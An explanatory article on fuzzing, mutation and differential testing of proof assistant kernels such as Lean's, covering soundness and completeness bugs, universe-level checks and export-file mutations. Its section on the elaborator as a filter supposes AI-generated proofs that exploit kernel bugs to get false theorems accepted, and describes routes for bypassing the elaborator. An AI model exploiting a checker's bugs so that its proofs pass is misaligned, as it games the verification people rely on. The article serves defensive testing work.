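# Fuzzing and differential testing of proof assistant kernels

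## What a proof kernel checks and what counts as a bug

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language and checking every step. Mathematicians use proof assistants to prove theorems, and engineers use them to prove that software or hardware meets its specification. Widely used proof assistants include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle, the HOL systems (HOL4, HOL Light and their relatives) and Metamath. Most are large programs with so much automation that no one can guarantee all of it is correct. Their designers therefore have one small part, the kernel, check every proof, and a theorem counts as proved only if the kernel accepts its proof. A kernel bug can make a false theorem look proved, while a bug elsewhere usually just wastes the user's time.

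Two methods from ordinary software testing can help find such errors. Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to find faults. Differential testing means giving the same input to several programs that should agree and examining every disagreement.

Kernel correctness matters more now that machines write proofs too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers), which he had developed with the company's model Claude. Lean's official kernel and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. A day after its release, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*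 (2026). Alpöge's colleagues have since cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), checks of that version found no errors either. In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution, the International Business Times reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million Prize* (2026).

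### From source text to declaration

Here is a short Lean theorem, that adding a number to zero gives the number back:

```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
```

The lines after `by` are instructions for building a proof. Lean's elaborator, the untrusted front end, carries them out and fills in whatever the user left implicit, for instance that `0` means the natural number zero. The result is a declaration with a name, a statement and a proof term, which is a proof written as an expression whose type is the theorem. Without its hidden arguments, and slightly simplified, the term looks like this:

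```
fun n => Nat.rec rfl (fun k ih => congrArg Nat.succ ih) n
```

One can read this term as a function that takes any `n` and returns a proof that `0 + n = n`. The kernel works out the term's type piece by piece and compares it with the theorem's statement. If the two match, the kernel adds the declaration to the environment, the ordered collection of everything it has accepted, and later proofs may use the theorem. The check is the same whether a person, a tactic or a language model produced the term.

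`Nat` is an inductive type, which is defined by listing the ways to build its elements. An element of `Nat` is either zero or the successor of another element. The kernel uses this list to generate `Nat.rec`, the recursor, which is the type's induction and recursion principle. Given a proof for zero and a method for turning a proof for `k` into a proof for `k + 1`, it yields a proof for every `n`. Nobody supplies a proof that the recursor is right, so any error in generating it becomes part of the logic. The kernel must also reject inductive types where building an element could require a function that takes elements of the same type as input, because allowing them would lead to a contradiction. Nested inductive types, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of trees, need the most bookkeeping.

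In the zero case of the example, the goal is `0 + 0 = 0` and the proof is `rfl`, which only shows that a thing equals itself. The kernel accepts it because `0 + 0` computes to `0`. This is definitional equality, the relation by which a kernel treats two expressions as the same after computation. In the successor case, `0 + (k + 1)` computes to `(0 + k) + 1`, so it is enough to apply "successor" to both sides of the induction hypothesis `ih`. Besides arithmetic, Lean's definitional equality covers unfolding definitions, running recursors, and identifying any two proofs of the same proposition. Much of the kernel's optimisation is in checking definitional equality, since computing with large numbers one successor at a time would be impractically slow.

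Types themselves have types. `Nat` belongs to `Type`, which belongs to `Type 1`, which belongs to `Type 2`, and so on. The index in this sequence is called the universe level. A type that contained all types, including itself, would lead to a contradiction through a paradox of self-reference. Because a definition can work at many levels, level expressions can contain variables and operations such as "the larger of u and v". *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) defines two level expressions as equivalent if they have the same value under every assignment of numbers to their variables. The kernel has to decide equivalence correctly, because treating two different levels as equivalent could allow the paradox.

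### Three kernel designs

In both Lean and Rocq, the kernel receives a finished proof term and checks its type. The term remains available after the check, so anyone can store it, alter it or pass it to a second program, which makes such kernels convenient to test. The drawback is a fairly complicated kernel, with inductive types, universe levels and a small evaluator. Lean's designers hoped to do better than Rocq, where, as Carneiro recounts, news of unsoundness came periodically because many kernel features interacted. Users reported no soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel over its entire release history. Lean 4 then added fast arithmetic on large integers, nested inductive types and built-in projections (direct access to the fields of a structure), largely for performance, and these additions introduced some soundness bugs.

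Isabelle and the HOL systems follow a design from LCF, a prover that Robin Milner's group built in the 1970s. A theorem is a value of a protected data type in the programming language ML, and only the kernel's own functions can create such values. One function might take the theorems "p implies q" and "p" and return the theorem "q", or fail if the two do not fit together. HOL Light has ten such primitive rules. Other code can call these functions in any order, millions of times. Normally the system keeps only the resulting theorem, not a proof term. A tester therefore has to produce sequences of function calls, and a second checker needs a recording of the calls to repeat the proof. The design also depends on ML's protection of the data type. If a program could get around that protection, it could forge theorems even if the rules had no errors.

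Metamath has neither types nor computation in its core. A Metamath database is a text file of axioms and theorems, each a string of symbols, and a proof is a list of labels that refer to earlier entries. The verifier reads the labels in order and keeps a stack of statements. When a label names an earlier theorem, the verifier:

1. takes as many statements off the stack as that theorem has hypotheses;
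2. works out which string must replace each variable;
3. checks that the hypotheses then match symbol for symbol;
4. puts the conclusion on the stack, with the same replacements made.

At the end of a Metamath proof, exactly one statement must remain, the one being proved. The only real complication is that side conditions require the strings replacing two given variables to have no variable in common. A verifier can be a few hundred lines long, and people have written many. Even the axioms of logic and set theory are entries in the database, so a verifier has nothing about numbers or sets built in. It can go wrong only in reading the file, substituting, or enforcing the side conditions.

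### Soundness bugs, completeness bugs and crashes

A soundness bug is a fault that makes a checker accept something the logic does not allow. In the worst case the bug leads to a proof of False, an accepted proof of a contradiction, and then two lines are enough for any statement whatever:

```
theorem oops : False := ...   -- a term the kernel wrongly accepts
theorem anything (P : Prop) : P := False.elim oops
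```

`False` is an inductive type with no constructors, so its recursor has no cases to cover and turns an element of `False` into a proof of any proposition `P`. If a kernel bug lets someone construct such an element, the kernel's acceptance of a proof is no longer evidence that the theorem holds, at least when the proof might have used the bug.

Not every soundness bug leads to a proof of False. A kernel may accept an ill-typed term that happens to be harmless, and someone then has to find out whether a contradiction follows from it. The distinction also matters for verified checkers. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, describes con-leche, a Lean checker with a formal proof of consistency. He explains that "consistent" here means that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. If set theory is itself consistent, this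 rules out a proof of False, but it does not quite rule out accepting a declaration that Lean's official rules would reject.

A completeness bug makes a checker reject something the logic allows. It is less harmful than a soundness bug, because the user sees an error message and no false theorem gets through. Lean's definitional equality is undecidable in general, so every checker, including the official kernel, must fail to accept some inputs that the rules permit. Whether a given rejection is a bug or a known limit therefore depends partly on what users can reasonably expect.

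Crashes come third, together with running out of memory and never finishing. Most are only a nuisance because the proof is not accepted, just as if the kernel had rejected it. Memory corruption is more serious because a checker that keeps running afterward might report the wrong verdict. Lean therefore now also ships a version of its official kernel with a hardened memory allocator, which, as de Moura explains, turns corruption into an abort instead of a silently wrong answer.

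Users will blame the kernel for some failures that originate elsewhere. According to the Lean reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anyone meant. If a user defines "prime" wrongly, the kernel will correctly accept theorems about the wrong numbers. It will also correctly accept a theorem that depends on a false axiom the user added. A deeper failure occurs when the kernel implements the rules faithfully but the rules are inconsistent. Carneiro proved the type theory of Lean 3 consistent relative to standard set theory with some additional assumptions about large infinite sets, but reported that the proof no longer applied directly after the changes in Lean 4. Testing can uncover a contradiction in the rules, but correcting the program will not remove it.

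### Why ordinary use tests a kernel poorly

Lean's kernel checks every theorem in Mathlib, a library of millions of lines of mathematics. This tests completeness well, because users would quickly notice if the kernel rejected valid proofs. But it is weak evidence of soundness, because almost all the proofs in Mathlib are valid, and a kernel that accepted everything would pass them too.

Users often write invalid proofs, but the elaborator catches nearly all of them first. It does its own type checking, reports an error and never sends the bad declaration to the kernel. The kernel code that only rejects malformed input therefore gets very little exercise. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (Leonardo de Moura, 2026) describes an example from July 2026, in which the front end would have caught the ill-typed term and the bug was reachable only by sending a declaration directly to the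 kernel. Hand-written tests do not fill this gap reliably. Carneiro argues that testing helps most with frequent, low-impact faults, whereas soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never thought of the error condition and so never wrote a test for it. This is a fair objection to test suites that developers write themselves, but it has less force against fuzzing, which generates inputs that nobody had to think of.

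The elaborator is a good filter only when people use it as intended. The developers of Lean call a proof attempt "honest" if its goal is a valid proof, even if the attempt is buggy, and "malicious" if it sets out to mislead the user or exploit a bug. They count AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed as malicious, mainly as a precaution. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

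### Where a tester can get in

A tester can approach the kernel from several places, and the choice largely determines which faults can show up and what they mean.

Source text is the obvious choice of input. It needs no special tools and exercises the entire system, but most randomly generated text will not parse, and any that does must still pass the elaborator, with the result just described.

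A program inside the prover's process gets much closer to the kernel. Lean users write their own tactics and commands in Lean, and such a metaprogram can build a declaration by hand and submit it to the kernel without going through the elaborator. In an LCF-style system, any ML program can likewise call the kernel's functions directly. But a program in the same process can do much more than call the kernel. In their note on version 4.32.1, the Lean developers (2026) describe a soundness bug that a malicious metaprogram could exploit only from within the kernel's own process, where they say it already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted. They fixed the bug anyway. A tester who reports a result of this kind should show that the kernel checked the declaration and got it wrong, since getting an unchecked theorem past the kernel is much weaker evidence of a kernel bug.

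An export file avoids that confusion. It is an environment written out in a plain format that a separate program can check, and no user code runs while a checker reads it. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the Riemann proof in this form so that any malicious code in the sources could not run during the check. The format also helps with testing, because a generator can write any declaration into a file, including ones no elaborator would produce, and several checkers can read the same file. A Metamath database is both the source text and the export file.

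The last kind of input is the binary library file, which stores compiled developments so that a prover can load them quickly. Lean's binary library files end in `.olean`. The tool lean4checker reruns the declarations in these files through the kernel but does not validate the file format. The Lean reference manual lists invalid pointers and invalid string data among the things an attacker could put in them. Fuzzing these files is likely to find many crashes, but most will concern the loader and have little to do with the logic.

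### The oracle problem and differential testing

An oracle is whatever a tester uses to determine the correct verdict for a given input, and a good one is hard to find for a proof kernel. Fuzzers for ordinary software can often use a crude oracle that treats any crash as a bug, but a soundness bug doesn't crash the kernel. The kernel accepts an invalid declaration as it would a valid one.

Testers do have partial oracles. Accepting a proof of False that uses no extra axioms is certainly an error, but a random generator will almost never produce such a proof. A tester can also build inputs whose correct verdict follows from how they were made, for example by following the typing rules at every step, and then treat every rejection as suspicious. If a verified checker such as con-leche accepts an environment, that environment provably has a model, barring errors in the underlying compiler and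 runtime, but a rejection may only mean that the checker is incomplete.

Differential testing does not require knowing the right answer in advance. The tester gives the same input to two or more checkers for the same logic and compares their verdicts. If checker A accepts and checker B rejects, then either A has a soundness bug or B has a completeness bug or limit. A person still has to check the rules of the logic to determine which, but the method narrows perhaps millions of inputs to the few worth examining. The comparison has to distinguish rejection from a decline, which means that the input uses a feature the checker does not support. Otherwise, meaningless disagreements will overwhelm the tester.

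This requires independent checkers, that is, separately written programs that check proofs of the same logic. Lean has three main ones to compare:

- The official kernel, in C++, is the one Lean itself uses.
- nanoda, by Chris Bailey, is an independent checker in Rust.
- lean4lean, by Mario Carneiro, is a checker in Lean itself, which Carneiro is also working to verify formally.

Since version 4.35.0 (October 2026), a single command re-checks a development with all three, as well as with con-leche and its Rust translation, con-ron. De Moura asks users to report any proof on which the kernels disagree. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison site.

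Differential testing misses a bug when all the checkers are wrong about the same input, because their results agree. The likelihood of this common-mode failure depends on how independent the programs are. Using different programming languages helps against compiler errors and memory faults, but not against a mistake in reasoning that one author copied from another. lean4lean's treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, and de Moura reports that the bug of July 2026 affected both.

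## Generating proof terms from grammars and typing rules

Two checkers can disagree about an input only if it reaches code where they differ, and ordinary proofs rarely do. A tester can get more unusual inputs by mutating existing proofs or by generating new ones from scratch. Generation can produce declarations that no mathematician would write, but a kernel rejects almost everything a naive generator produces, usually within the first few steps of checking.

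A toy language makes the problem easy to count. Chandra and Bodik (2017), in *Bonsai*, start with a language of numbers and truth values that has four kinds of expression:

```
exp ::= zero | succ exp | zero? exp | if exp exp exp
```

Here `succ` adds one to a number, and `zero?` tests whether a number is zero. The condition of an `if` must be a truth value, and the two branches must have the same type. Chandra and Bodik wrote a type checker for this language that omits the check on the branches. The task is to find a program that the checker accepts but that fails when run.

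### Random trees from a grammar

The simplest generator uses only the grammar. It starts with an empty slot, fills it with a random kind of expression, and does the same for each new slot the expression creates. Near a size limit, it chooses only `zero` so the tree stops growing.

Every expression generated from the grammar parses, but most break the typing rules. For example, `succ (zero? zero)` adds one to a truth value. Only 3 of the 24 expressions with five nodes are well typed, and only 35 of the 730 with eight nodes. The share falls as expressions grow because each node must have a type that its parent accepts.

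Just two of the 730 expose the missing check. This is one of them:

```
succ (if (zero? (succ zero)) zero (zero? zero))
```

The faulty checker gives the whole `if` the type of its first branch, a number, and accepts the program. At run time the condition is false, so the `if` returns the truth value in its second branch, and adding one to it fails. The other program has `zero?` in place of the outer `succ`.

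Random proof terms type-check far less often than random terms in the toy language. The toy language has two types, whereas in Lean every theorem statement is a type, so a random argument almost never has the type that a random function expects. The term must also name constants that exist and give each one the right number of universe levels. The kernel will usually reject the term at one of the first applications it checks, before it reaches the more intricate code for recursors and definitional equality. Grammar-based generation still takes little effort and tests the file reader and the earliest checks, but a tester may learn little more from a million such terms than from a thousand.

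### Building a term backwards from its type

Type-directed generation starts with a type and builds a term that has it, using the typing rules in reverse. Suppose the goal is this type, which states that `B` follows from `A` and "A implies B":

```
(A B : Prop) → A → (A → B) → B
```

1. The goal is a function type, so the term begins with `fun A B a f =>`. Inside the function, `a` is a proof of `A`, and `f` turns a proof of `A` into a proof of `B`. The remaining goal is `B`.
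2. The generator lists everything in scope that could produce a proof of `B`. Only `f` can, so it writes `f` with an open slot for the argument. The remaining goal is `A`.
3. The proof `a` fits the slot, and the finished term is `fun A B a f => f a`.

If several candidates fit, the generator picks one at random. If none fits, it goes back and changes an earlier choice.

In the toy language, this method would never waste time on `succ (zero? zero)`. But if the generator follows the correct typing rules, it will also never produce either of the two programs that expose the bug, because both are ill-typed. The type fuzzers that Chandra and Bodik describe avoid this problem by following the rules of the checker under test, including its mistakes, and then running the program to see if it fails. That second step isn't available for a proof kernel, because nothing crashes when an accepted theorem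 is false. Correctly typed terms therefore mostly test a kernel's completeness, and a search for soundness bugs also needs terms that are almost well-typed.

Dependent types cause a more basic difficulty, because a type can state any theorem. The generator has to find a proof by induction if the goal is `(n : Nat) → 0 + n = n`, and has to settle an open conjecture if that is the goal. Finding a term of a given type is proof search, which no algorithm can do for every goal. Even checking a candidate term requires a test for definitional equality. If the generator uses the kernel's test, it will share the kernel's mistakes and never produce the terms that would reveal them.

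A generator can avoid proof search by not choosing a goal in advance. It keeps a stock of terms whose types it knows, applies a function from the stock to arguments that fit, adds the result to the stock, and accepts whatever theorem results. This suits LCF-style kernels particularly well, since they build every theorem that way, but most of the theorems it produces are uninteresting.

A type-directed generator tends to produce functions that ignore their arguments, because the easiest way to fill a slot for a number is `zero` or the nearest variable. In `(fun n => zero) t`, the kernel checks the type of `t` but doesn't need to compute its value, so an error in that computation goes undetected. Lean's rule that any two proofs of a proposition are equal has a similar effect, since the kernel can accept the equality without comparing the proofs. A generator for kernel testing should therefore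 favour terms whose result depends on all their parts, for instance by preferring variables it has not used yet.

Testers usually shrink a failing input by trying smaller and smaller versions until no smaller one fails. Typing rules make this harder, because deleting part of a valid term usually makes it invalid for some uninteresting reason. In *Programmable Property-Based Testing*, Keles, Frank and colleagues (2026) describe a remedy called integrated shrinking, which simplifies the random choices that drove the generator and then reruns the generator, so the smaller input obeys every rule that the generator enforces. They note that the traditional method, which uses a separate shrinking function, can often reach substantially smaller inputs.

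### Trying every small term

Exhaustive enumeration makes no random choices. It lists all terms of one node, uses those to build all terms of two nodes, and so on up to a size limit. The toy language has 1,069 expressions of at most eight nodes, so testing them all takes almost no time and is certain to find the missing check. However, the number of expressions roughly triples with each added node, and it grows much faster in a realistic proof language.

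Small terms are enough to find a bug only if one of them triggers it. In a personal account, Donaldson (2026) recalls the "small scope hypothesis", that most defects in a model show up in small instances. His own experience supports it. In work on the specifications of two languages for graphics processors, every problem his group found appeared in programs of modest size. After the fixes, they searched well beyond that size and found nothing more. He adds that a bounded search cannot rule out larger problematic examples. The hypothesis seems plausible for a self-contained part of a proof kernel, such as universe levels. It seems less plausible for a bug that needs a nested inductive type, its recursor and a particular computation in one declaration, because even the smallest example may be too large to reach by enumeration.

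Bonsai uses a constraint solver to search a far larger space of programs without listing them. It represents an unknown program as a binary tree. Each node has two unknowns, which are whether it is a leaf and, if so, which symbol it holds. Running the type checker on this unknown program produces a logical formula that is true of exactly the programs the checker accepts. Running the interpreter in the same way produces a formula for the programs that fail. The solver then looks for a program that satisfies both formulas.

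Chandra and Bodik covered about 10^50 candidate lambda calculus programs in 20 seconds this way, compared with 10^25 for the standard symbolic representation. On part of an existing set of benchmarks, Bonsai was about 600 times as fast as a fuzzer that generates syntactically correct programs and 12 times as fast as a type fuzzer. Its counterexamples were, on average, about a tenth of the size of the type fuzzer's. Within minutes it produced a counterexample for a soundness error in Scala's type system, which no automated tool had done before.

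None of this applies directly to Lean's kernel, because Bonsai needs a compact executable model of the checker, whereas the kernel is a C++ program with large integers and many optimisations. Bonsai can also compare two versions of a type checker and produce a program that one accepts and the other rejects. This feature is probably more useful for kernels, because it doesn't need a program to fail at run time. For example, a tester could write small models of two procedures for comparing universe levels and use the solver to find a pair of levels on which they differ.

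### Tests with a known verdict

The kernel should accept any term that a generator builds by correct typing rules. To produce a term that the kernel should reject, the generator can alter a valid term, but the change must be certain to make the term invalid. Swapping one proof of `A` for another, for instance, leaves the term valid.

An easy way to generate arithmetic tests is to start with the number 5, replace it with `2 + 3`, then replace the 3 with a recursor call that returns 3, and continue until the expression is complicated. Because each replacement preserves the value, the tester knows without evaluating the expression that the kernel must accept `rfl` as a proof that it equals 5 and reject `rfl` as a proof that it equals 6.

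Equifuzz uses a similar construction to test commercial programs that check whether a hardware design matches its software specification. It generates complicated software designs that are equivalent to trivial hardware. *Testing Program Analyzers and Verifiers* (Christakis, Donaldson et al., 2025) reports that Equifuzz found seven cases of unsoundness and five of incompleteness, all of which the vendors confirmed. Donaldson also describes how a completeness bug can lead to a soundness bug. When a checker wrongly fails to prove an equivalence, it prints a counterexample, which often contains the wrong value it computed. The tester then asks the checker to prove that the design produces this value, and it often succeeds. The same follow-up is worth trying when a proof kernel wrongly rejects a term.

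More detailed figures exist for Dafny, a programming language in which programmers annotate their code with specifications. Dafny's verifier checks the code against its specifications by translating both into logical formulas and passing them to an automatic solver. The verifier is not a proof kernel and is much larger than one, so its bug counts help in evaluating the testing method but are little use for estimating how many bugs a kernel is likely to have.

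Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*, built a fuzzer for it, XDsmith. To know the right verdict in advance, they restricted the generator to programs without loops, recursion or input, each of which therefore has exactly one possible execution. XDsmith proceeds as follows:

1. It generates a random well-typed program from a grammar with type constraints.
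2. It runs the program and records what went into and came out of every method.
3. It writes those recorded values into the specification as preconditions and postconditions.
4. It adds assertions that are true in that one execution, or deliberately false.

Accepting a program with a false assertion is a soundness bug in the verifier, while rejecting a program whose assertions are all true is only a potential completeness bug, because no verifier for a language like Dafny can prove everything that is true. In three months of continuous testing, XDsmith found 31 previously unknown bugs. Ten came from testing the verifier, and the other 21 came from testing the compilers that translate Dafny into C#, Java, Go and JavaScript. Dafny's developers confirmed all 31 and had fixed eight by the time of publication.

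Two later fuzzers, fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz, cover far more of the language, including loops. Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues report 24 new bugs that XDsmith could not have found in *Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language*. Dafny's developers had confirmed 18 of these and fixed nine. All 24 are compiler bugs, because the team switched the verifier off to test more programs. They classify nine of the 24 as soundness bugs, meaning that the compiled program ran but behaved differently from its source, and none of these involved a false proof.

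Donaldson and colleagues met several problems that could also affect a similar campaign against a kernel. Some easily triggered bugs, which they call "fuzz blockers", came up so often that they hid other bugs until someone fixed them or the testers changed the generator to avoid them. Some apparent bugs were actually gaps in Dafny's language definition, which its developers then clarified. Comparing the compilers' outputs could not reveal errors in the code that all of them share, so the team also wrote a separate interpreter to compute the expected output. So far, the interpreter has not caught any case where all the compilers produced the same wrong result, and comparing the compilers' outputs has been the most effective method for fuzz-d.

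Comparable figures for proof kernels are harder to find. Donaldson discusses fuzzing for formal-methods tools, including Dafny, hardware equivalence checkers and Frama-C, a C program analyser in which random testing led to fifty fixes, but does not mention proof kernels. The talk titles from the 2025 seminar that Christakis and colleagues document do not mention them either. Neither source surveys proof assistants, so someone may well have fuzzed Lean, Rocq, Isabelle or one of the HOL systems with random terms.

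### Testing every small universe level

Universe levels are a good place to start with a kernel, because the expressions are tiny and the right answers are easy to compute. With two variables, the grammar is:

```
level ::= 0 | u | v | succ level | max level level | imax level level
```

The unusual operation is `imax`, which Lean uses to find the level of a function type from the level `a` of its inputs and the level `b` of its outputs. *Encoding impredicative hierarchy of type universes with variables* (Géran, 2023) defines `imax a b` as 0 if `b` is 0 and as the larger of `a` and `b` otherwise. Level 0 contains the propositions, so this rule ensures that "for every x, P(x)" is still a proposition however large the type of `x` is.

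This grammar yields 3 expressions of one node, 3 of two nodes, 21 of three, 57 of four and 327 of five. That makes 411 expressions, and 168,921 ordered pairs. The order is worth keeping because a kernel may process the left and right sides differently. The test then runs like this:

1. Evaluate each expression for all values of `u` and `v` from 0 to 3. This takes 6,576 evaluations and gives each expression a list of 16 numbers.
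2. For each pair `a` and `b`, send the kernel a function that returns its argument unchanged, with the stated type `Sort a → Sort b`, where `Sort a` is the universe at level `a`. The kernel should accept this exactly when `a` and `b` are equal. The declaration has to bypass the elaborator.
3. Compare the kernel's verdict with the two lists.

If the lists differ and the kernel accepts, it has a soundness bug, because two levels are unequal if any choice of numbers gives them different values. If the lists match and the kernel rejects, it probably has a completeness bug, but agreement at small values doesn't prove the levels equal. For example, `succ (succ 0)` and `max (succ (succ 0)) u` agree when `u` is 0, 1 or 2 and differ when it is 3. For any fixed range, there is a longer pair of the same form that agrees throughout the range and differs just beyond it.

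Real bugs have occurred within these 168,921 pairs. On 18 October 2022, Shastri reported in *Bug in kernel level normalization* that Lean 4's kernel lost a successor when it simplified expressions such as `succ (imax u v)`. The first symptom was that the kernel rejected a valid definition that the elaborator had accepted. Eight days later, Shastri used the same bug to get the kernel to accept a definition with the wrong level, and a little over an hour after that, Mario Carneiro turned this into a proof of False. Donaldson describes the same path from completeness bug to soundness bug for hardware checkers.

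Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "level-imax-normalization"* checks for this kind of mistake with the pair `imax 0 v` and `succ (imax 0 v)`, which are 0 and 1 when `v` is 0. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "level-imax-leq"*, nanoda, the independent checker in Rust, had a related fault and accepted a proof of False that relied on treating `succ (imax u v)` as no larger than `imax u v`. nanoda has since been fixed. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* shows no wrong verdict for version 4.35.0 of the official kernel.

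The set also contains a completeness bug. *Simplification of imax 1 u* (Shastri, 2022) reports that Lean did not simplify `imax 1 u` to `u`, although the two are equal at every value. An exhaustive run would have included all of these pairs. This is partly hindsight, since people tend to reduce a bug to its smallest form before they report it.

A search with a language model reported that Lean's kernel rejected another true equation:

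```
imax v (imax u w) = imax u (imax v w)
```

Each side has five nodes, but the third variable puts the equation outside the set of 411. Adding `w` to the grammar gives 852 expressions and 725,904 ordered pairs, still few enough to try them all. Here are some sample values:

| u | v | w | imax u w | imax v w | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
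| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Here a short proof shows that the two levels agree at every value. If `w` is 0, both inner expressions are 0, and so are both sides. If `w` is positive, both inner expressions are positive, so every `imax` behaves like `max` and each side is the largest of the three numbers. The equation also follows from Géran's result that `imax u (imax v w)` equals `max (imax u w) (imax v w)`, because exchanging `u` and `v` on the right-hand side only swaps the arguments of `max`.

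The equation is true, so rejecting it is a completeness bug, and a user whose definition depends on it has to write the levels differently. Lean's kernel simplifies both levels with a fixed set of rules and compares the results. The bug occurs because those rules do not reduce every pair of equal levels to the same form.

Géran gives a complete method, which splits each level into simple pieces that each count only when certain variables are not zero, and proves that equal levels always end up with the same minimal set of pieces. In *Level normalization*, Carneiro (2025) implemented a version for lean4lean that converts the result back into an ordinary level expression. Some of its output looks odd. For example, it turns `u + 1` into `max 1 (imax (u+1) u)`, because the 1 always counts, while the piece `u + 1` counts only when `u` is not zero. With such a procedure, a tester can decide whether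 a rejected equation is true instead of guessing from small values. Small values are still useful for testing the procedure itself, since a mistake there could make two different levels look equal.

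## Mutating valid proofs and exported environments

Mutation starts with a proof that the kernel accepts and changes a small part of it. The constants in the mutant still exist, and nearly all of its functions still receive arguments of the right type, so the kernel reaches the changed part. It often gets further, because the change may only conflict with something later. A change deep inside a proof about a nested inductive type can therefore test code that random terms almost never reach.

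Mutation also supplies invalid declarations, which checker developers are short of because the elaborator filters them out. In *Negative lean kernel tests* (Hill, 2025), a thread on Lean's discussion forum, Aaron Hill and Julian Berman asked for invalid test cases for a checker they were writing. They had been using nanoda's test suite, but only two of its tests failed when they disabled all the code in their own checker that checks declarations. Chris Bailey, nanoda's author, pointed out that some of its negative tests depend on nanoda's settings and might not work with another checker, so the suite may be better than this result suggests. He also explained that such tests can be hard to write because an environment is too large to write by hand and the exporter needs Lean code that Lean has accepted. One way around this is to export a valid environment and then edit the file.

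### What an export file contains

The official exporter, lean4export, writes the modules a user selects and all their dependencies to a text file. *Export format*, a documentation page for checker developers, explains that the exporter is not trusted. The checker must verify whatever the file contains, and it prints the declarations back so that the user can see what it checked. An edited file is therefore a fair test, and a checker that accepts an invalid file has a bug regardless of where the file came from.

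The file lists names, universe levels, expressions and declarations. Each name, level and expression has a number, and later entries refer to it by that number. The current format writes each entry as a line of JSON, a common notation for structured data. Take the polymorphic identity function, which returns its argument unchanged and works for every type:

```
def id.{u} (A : Sort u) (a : A) : A := a
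```

In a simplified notation, without the JSON punctuation, its export file looks like this:

```
N1 = "id"     N2 = "u"     N3 = "A"     N4 = "a"
L1 = level parameter N2
E1 = Sort L1
E2 = variable 0
E3 = variable 1
E4 = (N4 : E2) → E3
E5 = (N3 : E1) → E4
E6 = fun (N4 : E2) => E2
E7 = fun (N3 : E1) => E6
definition N1, level parameters [N2], type E5, value E7
```

The names `A` and `a` are only for display. The file identifies a variable by the position of the function or function type that introduces it, counted outward from 0 for the nearest enclosing one. In `E4`, `A` is variable 0 in the type of `a`, where only `A` is in scope, and variable 1 in the result type, where `a` is also in scope.

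The file stores each distinct expression once. Later entries use `E2` three times. It stands for `A` in two of them and for `a` in the third, the body of `E6`.

### Mutating the identity function

Small edits to this file have quite different effects:

| Edit | Resulting definition | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Change the body of `E6` to `E3` | The value becomes `fun A a => A`, with the type unchanged | Reject |
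| Change the body of `E6` to variable 2 | The body refers to a variable that does not exist | Reject |
| Change the body of `E6` to `E3` and the result of `E4` to `E1` | The type becomes `(A : Sort u) → A → Sort u` and the value `fun A a => A` | Accept |
| Change `L1` from `u` to 1 | The identity function for types in `Type` only | Accept |

In the first mutant, the function should return an element of `A` but returns `A` itself, so the definition is ill-typed. To detect this, the kernel must infer the type of the whole value and compare it with the stated type. The second mutant leaves a variable unbound, which a checker can detect without inferring any types.

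The third mutant combines two edits, either of which alone would make the definition invalid. Together they turn the identity function into one that ignores `a` and returns the type `A`. This definition is valid, so a kernel that rejected it would have a completeness bug.

The last mutant is valid because its type and value share the entry `L1`, so they change together and still match. If the file had contained separate copies of `Sort u` for the type and the value, changing only one would have made the definition invalid. Sharing can also turn a small edit into a large one. Changing `E2` itself from variable 0 to variable 1 alters three places and leaves the type of `a` with an unbound variable.

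### Which mutations have a known verdict

A mutation tool for export files can apply the same kinds of edit to any declaration:

| Edit | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Point a reference at an entry that does not exist | Reject |
| Point a reference at a different expression | Depends on the file |
| Replace a variable with another one in scope | Depends on the file |
| Replace a variable with one outside every scope | Reject |
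| Add or remove a universe argument of a constant | Reject |
| Change a universe argument | Depends on the file |
| Change the structure named in a projection | Reject |
| Change a recursor's computation rule | Reject, unless the new rule is equivalent |
| Give two declarations the same name | Reject |

These verdicts assume that some declaration uses the edited entry, since a checker may ignore an expression that nothing refers to. In the forum thread, Bailey suggested most of the edits that a checker should always reject, and Lean Kernel Arena includes several of them among its 97 invalid test cases.

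In an older version of the format, the README of *A simple declaration exporter for Lean 4* gives this example of a projection, which extracts the second component of a pair:

```
1 #NS 0 Prod
0 #EV 0
1 #EJ 1 1 0
```

The last line defines expression 1 as a field of expression 0. The two numbers after `#EJ` give the structure's name, here `Prod`, and the field's position, counted from 0. If a mutation changes the name to that of another structure, the checker should detect that the value is still a pair. If it looked up the field's type under the new name without comparing that name with the value's own type, it would give the projection the wrong type, which could lead to a proof of False.

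Editing a recursor in an export file tests whether a checker uses the recursor's computation rules without verifying them. The file contains these rules, although a checker can generate them from the inductive type. For `Nat.rec`, one rule covers zero and the other covers successors. If a mutation makes the successor rule return the result for zero, a checker that copies the rule will compute with a recursor that the logic doesn't have. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a Rust checker that derives recursor behaviour instead of taking it from the file.

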